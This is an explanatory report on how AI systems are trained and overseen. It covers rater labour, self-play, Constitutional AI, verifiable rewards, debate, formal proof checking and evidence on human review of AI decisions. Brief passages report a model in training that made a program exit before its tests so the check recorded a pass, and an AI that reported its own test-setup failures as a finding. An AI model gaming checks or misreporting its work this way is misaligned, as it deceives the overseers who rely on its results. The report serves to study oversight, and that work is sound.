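Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. On 4 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the highest-paying platform advertised $300 an hour to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, and the lowest-paying advertised $24. Workers can also earn less than the advertised rate. The mathematics student's platform advertised $50 an hour, but half of the tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25, and he earned nothing for a question that the model solved too easily.

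The work is insecure even when it pays well. About 30,000 people work each week through Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days of her starting, and nobody had told her which company's model she was training. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

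These conditions can affect the ratings as well as the raters. Someone with a few minutes can judge whether an answer is polite and well organised, but checking its facts takes longer, so a tight time limit favours answers that merely look good. Raters may also let a chatbot do the rating, in which case the laboratory unknowingly trains on a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it had caught some of them using AI to critique AI. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a similar report about people who rate chats for OpenAI.

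## Training with fewer people: self-play, AI raters and automatic checks, 2016–2026

Because human ratings are expensive and sometimes wrong, researchers also looked for ways to train systems with much less human input. They had programs play against themselves, used models to judge other models, and checked answers automatically. Some argued that human input limits a system, because training it to imitate people or win their approval does little to encourage it to try things people wouldn't think of.

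### Go without human games

AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, trained on about 30 million positions from people's games on an internet Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

In October 2017 David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. Its neural network started with random settings. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicted the result. Training repeated four steps:

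1. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone.
2. The program played the moves it had found against itself until the game ended. The rules then gave a result z, which was 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and reduced the prediction error, (z − v)². If the network had given a player 0.6 and that player lost, the error was (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56.
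4. The improved network guided the next games.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same learning method but had started by learning from human games. Master also relied on features that people had designed, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

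Silver and his colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's solely to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day.

Self-play depends on having a rule for deciding who won. Human players usually finish a game of Go by agreeing which stones are dead, so Silver and his colleagues trained their program under a variant of the rules that lets a computer score any final position. The program could also play millions of games at no risk to anyone. A bank learning from its loans has no comparable rule for scoring results, and it can't experiment without risk.

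Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, and its most effective method was to make KataGo misjudge a large ring of stones. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. A strong human player learned its method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The method had rarely come up in KataGo's games against copies of itself, so self-play hadn't taught it a defence.

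### From the bitter lesson to the era of experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalized from such results in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helped at first but later got in the way. Search and learning, which could use more computing power, eventually outperformed those programs in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

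Sutton criticised writing researchers' knowledge into programs, which is different from having people label or rate examples. The neural networks that succeeded in computer vision, one of his examples, had learned from ImageNet's human-checked images. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved, for instance into designing networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton makes a good case in the essay against writing Go strategy into a program, but he says much less about who should supply the program's examples or choose its goal.

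In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that the best human text was running out, and that imitating it couldn't take a system far beyond what people already know. They also objected to having raters judge an action before anyone has tried it, because a model then can't learn a better strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. For example, someone who reads a cake recipe can only guess what people who eat the cake would say about it.

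Their remedy was to let AI agents act over long periods and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, had started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Heart rate is a much less reliable measure of success than the result of a game of Go. A program rewarded for lowering it could recommend a drug that slows the heart, the kind of mismatch between measure and purpose that Wiener had warned about. Silver and Sutton proposed letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count. People would still judge, but they would judge the consequences of an action instead of the proposal. That works for baking a cake, but when an action could do serious harm, somebody has to judge it beforehand, as the people who blocked moves in Atari games did.

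### Principles in place of ratings

Conversation has no score either, but a model can take over some of the rating. Yuntao Bai and his colleagues at Anthropic described a way to do this, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. They began with a model that human ratings had made helpful, even to people with harmful requests, and wanted to make it harmless without asking anyone to rate harmful answers:

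1. The model answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticised its answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote it. It did this up to four times.
3. A model that had so far learned only from general text was trained to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. This new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which one better fitted a randomly chosen principle.
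5. A reward model learned from these judgements, and reinforcement learning followed as in RLHF.

The judging model gave a probability, which showed how close the decision was in a way that a human rater's plain choice does not. If it put 70% on answer A, the reward model learned to score A above answer B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. InstructGPT's reward model had used the same formula for human choices.

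Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, and it refused less evasively. The reward model still learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, more than 40% of the total, along with 182,831 AI comparisons about harm.

For judgements of harm, 16 written principles replaced thousands of human ratings. This makes the values easier to read and change, but a badly worded principle affects every judgement based on it. Bai and his colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project later asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, though researchers still had to turn the votes into a usable list. Overoptimisation also remained a problem. With too much training, the model began adding stock reassurances, such as telling users that they were valued and cared for.

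In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback for training models to summarise. Human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI feedback to the original model 71% of the time, and the one trained with human feedback 73% of the time. Evaluators had no preference when they compared the two trained models directly. This is strong evidence that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback for summaries, which models could already judge fairly well, but it doesn't show that a model can judge work it doesn't understand.

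### Answers a computer can mark

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used no human or AI judge for part of its training. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, which started from a model trained to predict text and then practised on problems in mathematics and programming. The main reward was verifiable, meaning that a computer compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the code against tests. A small extra reward encouraged the model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format. DeepSeek used no worked examples at this stage, and no reward model, because R1-Zero might learn to exploit one over a long training run.

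The model made several attempts at each problem, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. So somebody has to keep supplying problems that the model can solve only some of the time, much as uncertainty sampling selects headlines that a classifier is unsure about.

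R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps, though nobody had shown it how.

But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought human data back for the finished model, R1. R1 first learned from several thousand worked solutions, some of which people had tidied up. After a round of training with automatic checks, it learned from about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions. The final round combined automatic checks with reward models that stood in for human preferences on questions without a checkable answer. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. The problems, their solutions and most of the text used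 to train the original model had also come from people.

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models solved more problems than the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had a few hundred. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The models were fairly small, though, and later systems have proved theorems that no person had managed to prove.

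An automatic check can also be too narrow. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make a program exit before its tests ran, which the checking software recorded as a pass. A rater who read the code would have rejected it. The researchers found the problem by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning.

### Letting models argue

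Many questions have no automatic check and are too hard for a rater to judge alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models defend different answers and a person picks the winner. If a complete argument splits in two at each of 20 levels, it has more than a million end points, too many for a person to read. The debaters need to follow only the branch they disagree about, so the judge examines just 20 steps. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

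Most tests of debate have used long stories. The debaters can read the story and quote from it, while the judge sees only a question, two possible answers and the debate. Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tried this in 2023 with people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges rose from 48% to 76%.

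Part of that gain arose because a judge who hasn't read the story learns something from any accurate quotation, and software in Khan's experiment confirmed that the quotations were real. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore included tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see the whole problem but was worse at solving it than the debaters. In their 2024 results, debate still beat a single adviser, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. That is discouraging because a supervisor of an advanced model will often have all the documents but lack the skill to assess them.

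In 2025, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. At a 400-point gap, the weaker overseer won 51.7% of the time in their debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia and 10.0% when looking for hidden flaws in code. These are estimates from simplified games, and the debate result is no better than guessing between two answers.

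A dishonest debater can also divide a false claim into so many plausible parts that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules in 2025, under which one model breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without using much more computing than a dishonest one, provided the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Experiments are needed to determine whether real arguments meet that condition.

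Researchers have also trained a stronger model on a weaker one's labels, hoping that it would learn the task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task for which laboratories most need such help.

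### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics seems to offer the ideal automatic check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, and supplied about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" the next day.

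Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its title suggests. Suppose a model tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Lean will accept the proof, which is trivial because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number.

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the gradual version of this problem "statement drift". Their AI agents wrote a 126,367-line proof of an important theorem in quantum complexity in 63 days. People supervised the agents, and a shared plan guided repeated rounds of proving and review. The work corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof, so a formal check can find mistakes that human specialists missed.

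A valid formal proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a written proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Readers therefore couldn't rely on the paper to understand the checked proof.

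On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind physicists' account of the strong nuclear force. The written proof had 1,147 pages and the Lean version about a million lines. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how five physicists, chaired by David Gross, compared the definitions and problem statements in the code with the standard ones, and the code with the written argument. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

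The examination found two problems that the kernel could not have detected. Douglas and colleagues explained on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. OpenAI also had not properly credited the earlier work the proof rests on. Mint traces its techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

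Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still disputes the theorem's significance. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, and argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Arthur Jaffe, one of the five examiners, wrote that description with Witten. Witten called the result a "very important milestone". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit also objects to OpenAI's description of a related result as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. Running Lean again wouldn't settle either dispute, because both are about how people describe a theorem.

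AI may take over some of this work. Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. Someone would still have to decide whether those explanations were faithful.

### Work without an answer key

Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those needing judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding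 about the models.

Those criteria resemble the lists that professionals now write for training, and a partial score can make the work look better than it is. Hong and colleagues stress that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. They had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

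In November Epoch published another round with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Using models instead of people to grade such work is also risky, because models tend to favour their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. If a laboratory used such a model as a rater, training could reward the faults that Epoch's staff had marked down.

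In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. Verifiable rewards would help explain such a gap, since a model can practise a checkable task millions of times without waiting for a person to check its answers.

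Even so, models are improving quickly at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance jobs, which took people 29 hours on average. Professionals judge each result by comparing it with what the freelancer delivered. The best model completed 2.5% of the jobs to a client's standard in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% by 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report. The models do well at logos and written reports but often fail at building plans, which require many files to be consistent with one another.

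## Whether a human reviewer improves an AI's decisions, 1954–2026

Organisations often have a person check an AI's decisions because they expect the person to catch mistakes and otherwise do no harm. Psychologists had reason to doubt this before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole. He found 16 to 20, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

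In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' judgments with formal rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts often did equally well, but they were substantially more accurate in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. One advantage of a rule is that it weighs the same facts the same way every time.

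Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people override a rule. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare. Anyone sensible who knew about the injury would reject the formula's prediction, because a person can recognise at once that this fact outweighs the others.

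People see too many exceptions to statistical rules. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that when experts were free to depart from a statistical rule, they made more mistaken changes than correct ones. How often a reviewer is right to override a decision therefore matters more than whether the reviewer can.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI gets a share p of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, and also changes a share f of the correct decisions into wrong ones. The error rate after review is

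p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if

pc > (1 − p)f

The left side is the errors she removes, and the right side is the errors she adds. The two sides are equal when p = f / (c + f).

Take a loan officer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils only 3% of its correct decisions, and give her 10,000 decisions to review:

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
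| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors she corrects | 600 | 120 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 270 | 294 |
| Errors after review | 670 | 374 |

The same officer removes 330 errors in the first case and adds 174 in the second. Her break-even point is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If the bank switches to a better AI and she reviews its decisions the same way, her review can go from useful to harmful.

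The condition is equivalent to c/f > (1 − p)/p. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. At 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely, and at 0.1%, more than 999 times. A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to change a correct decision as a wrong one, so c equals f, and she reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

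In practice, c and f also change with the AI. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds one may stop looking, as Mackworth's volunteers did at the clock. She may also override the AI less often, which lowers f. If both c and f fall to zero, the review has no effect on accuracy.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every error has counted the same. Let a be the harm avoided when the reviewer corrects an error, and b the harm done when she introduces one. Review is then worthwhile if pca > (1 − p)fb, and the break-even point becomes

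p = fb / (ca + fb)

If the officer reviews only approvals, she corrects an error when she refuses someone who would have defaulted and adds one when she refuses someone who would have repaid. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as a lost customer, her break-even point falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%, so reviewing the AI that is wrong 2% of the time becomes worthwhile. If a mistaken refusal did ten times as much harm as a default, the break-even point would rise to 33%.

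The applicant and the bank may disagree about these costs, and the formula can't resolve the disagreement. It also leaves out the officer's salary and the delay, which reduce any gain from the review.

### What reviewers achieve in practice

Meehl's argument reappears in probability notation in Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, along with counts from seven medical studies. Doctors first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The counts are detailed enough to work out c and f for each study:

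| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Errors corrected (c) | Correct answers spoiled (f) | Break-even AI error rate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 38% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 25% | 78% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 14% | 84% |
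| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 12% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 11% | 88% |

The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a far larger share than the endoscopists who assessed colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also changed a fifth of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, so their results were worse than the AI's alone. The endoscopists caught a smaller share of errors but seldom changed a correct answer, and their AI was wrong more often. Counting only the errors the doctors caught would therefore have been misleading for both groups.

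In all seven studies, doctors did better with the AI than without it. Doctors using the AI beat the AI alone only in the three studies where they had been at least slightly more accurate than it on their own. Campagner and colleagues call the other four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that description well, because its radiologists often overrode the AI, and did so too often when it was right.

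The studies did not compare one AI with another under controlled conditions. All four failures involved a simulated AI, and both studies with a real tool succeeded. Simulated errors may lack the patterns that help doctors learn when to distrust a real system. Even so, given their values of f, none of these groups would have improved on an AI that was wrong 5% of the time unless they had also become more reluctant to overrule it.

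### A hundred experiments, then four hundred papers

The largest body of evidence from before chatbots became common comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results scored in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

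On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.23. The combination therefore did not, on average, produce what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the most useful reviewers are those who still outperform the AI.

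The baseline is slightly unfair to teams because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever party was lucky, which makes the baseline a little too high on average. Most participants also had little time to learn their AI's weaknesses. These points might explain part of the loss of 0.23, but a loss of 0.54 is harder to explain this way.

Generative AI has not reversed the result. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 420 more recent papers, nearly all of them new. People with generative AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers and a model from another company made small checks. Because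 peer review takes time, most of the systems in these experiments were well behind the models of late 2026.

### Judges who override risk scores

Courts provide evidence from real decisions. In much of the United States, when judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but they can ignore it.

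It is hard to tell whether judges are right to do so, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. To address this, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang in 2023 used the fact that defendants are assigned to judges more or less by chance. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained, and their later behaviour helps researchers estimate what similar detained defendants would have done.

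They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but unhelpful details. This suggests that Meehl's broken-leg cases, in which a person knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, do occur, but few judges in this study could reliably recognise them.

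Overrides can also bring back the unequal treatment that a score was meant to reduce. A 2011 Kentucky law made release the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only a little and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

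A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared cases in which the judge saw a risk score with cases in which they did not. The score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but decisions based on the score alone would have been worse. The judges, the local rules and the quality of the scores differ between these studies, so no single figure describes what judicial review adds. A judge may also have a lawful reason, such as a threat to a particular witness, for a decision that looks like an error when researchers count only new arrests and missed hearings.

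### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors who consult a chatbot decide what to ask it, so they aren't quite reviewers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

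Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison overstates the model's ability in some respects. Goh and colleagues had refined its instructions beforehand, while the physicians got no training. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case in advance, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

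*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better procedure would help. It gave 70 physicians the same kind of cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to diagnose each case itself, compare its view with the physician's, and comment on where they disagreed. Physicians pasted in the whole case, so the results did not depend on their skill at writing questions. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary sources.

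This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how physicians used the chatbot. But the model alone scored 87% in the main analysis (the abstract gives 90%), so the physicians came close to its score but didn't exceed it. Other trials that report large gains often can't show whether people added anything. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without, but a student might have done just as well by copying the model's answers.

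### An adviser that gets worse

The strongest case for a human reviewer is that an AI might malfunction. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired the sounds with pictures from other recordings as a further sign of malfunction.

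In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and participants were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That 58% is also c, the share of errors they corrected. Half of the participants had recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly over the session. These participants could still hear the difference, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

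The 48 participants lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The decline was much faster than most real faults, and the participants had no patient to examine. There is no obvious reason why a slower decline in a busy clinic would be easier to notice, though this isn't certain.

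Wrong AI advice can mislead experienced specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI. Very experienced readers gave the right rating 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly a tendency to follow any advice that seems expert.

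An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Ten British screening readers detected a median of 39% of the cancers an AI had failed to mark, compared with 71% when they worked without the AI.

Like the bank's approver, a doctor who sees one case at a time can easily miss a pattern. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Regularly comparing a sample of the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses would quickly reveal a failure of that size. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to monitor for malfunctions instead of leaving it to the doctor at the bedside.

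### Explanations and confidence displays

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI, which are meant to help reviewers tell when it is wrong, made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found one possible reason in 2021. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, which lowers both f and c.

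The 2026 update is more encouraging because people gained more from an AI that explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. It compares people with and without the AI's help, so it doesn't show that explanations let them outperform the AI alone. The format of the advice also had a large effect in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a test with physicians reading radiology cases. However, neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses gave a significant gain over no advice.

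An explanation is most likely to help when checking it is easier than redoing the task. A box drawn around a shadow on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, and she can judge the shadow herself. A fluent paragraph supporting the diagnosis of a rare disease may take as much expertise to assess as the original case.

Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people adjusted their trust to the AI's displayed confidence, but that their joint accuracy with the AI didn't improve. Displaying confidence seems a more direct way to help reviewers, because it shows them which answers to doubt, but it helps only if the reviewer has knowledge the AI lacks. In the 2024 meta-analysis, confidence displays also had no significant effect.

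### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep it from influencing theirs. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs that make people think reduced their reliance on wrong advice, although people liked these designs less.

The medical trials give little support to the idea that people do better if they decide before seeing the AI's answer. In the heart-sound study, participants who decided first did no better overall, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in total scores, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the seven studies in the table, everyone decided first, and four of the groups still did worse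 than the AI.

The human can also influence the AI. In Everett's trial, the researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but in the transcripts the answer still appeared to affect its analysis. A bank that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the officer's view from the AI too.

Deciding first may still be worth the extra time for other reasons. It gives the employer a record of what people would have done unaided, which is needed to calculate c and f. It may also preserve people's skill. Sánchez reports that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, the share of procedures without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered only the three months before and after the introduction, and other changes could explain the fall.

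### Sending only some cases to people

Reviewing every decision is wasteful when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI that makes 200 errors in 10,000 loan decisions also gives a confidence score for each one, and the bank sends the officer only the 1,000 with the lowest scores. If those include 120 of the errors, their error rate is 12%, well above the officer's break-even point. She corrects 72 errors and changes about 26 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the total number of errors falls to 154, whereas it rose to 374 when she reviewed everything.

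The reviewer sees only the cases the AI was uncertain about, so she can't correct the 80 errors it made with confidence. The uncertain cases may also be difficult for her. If she corrected only 40% of the errors among them and changed 10% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, she would fix 48 errors and add 88.

The best test of this idea is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or the usual one.

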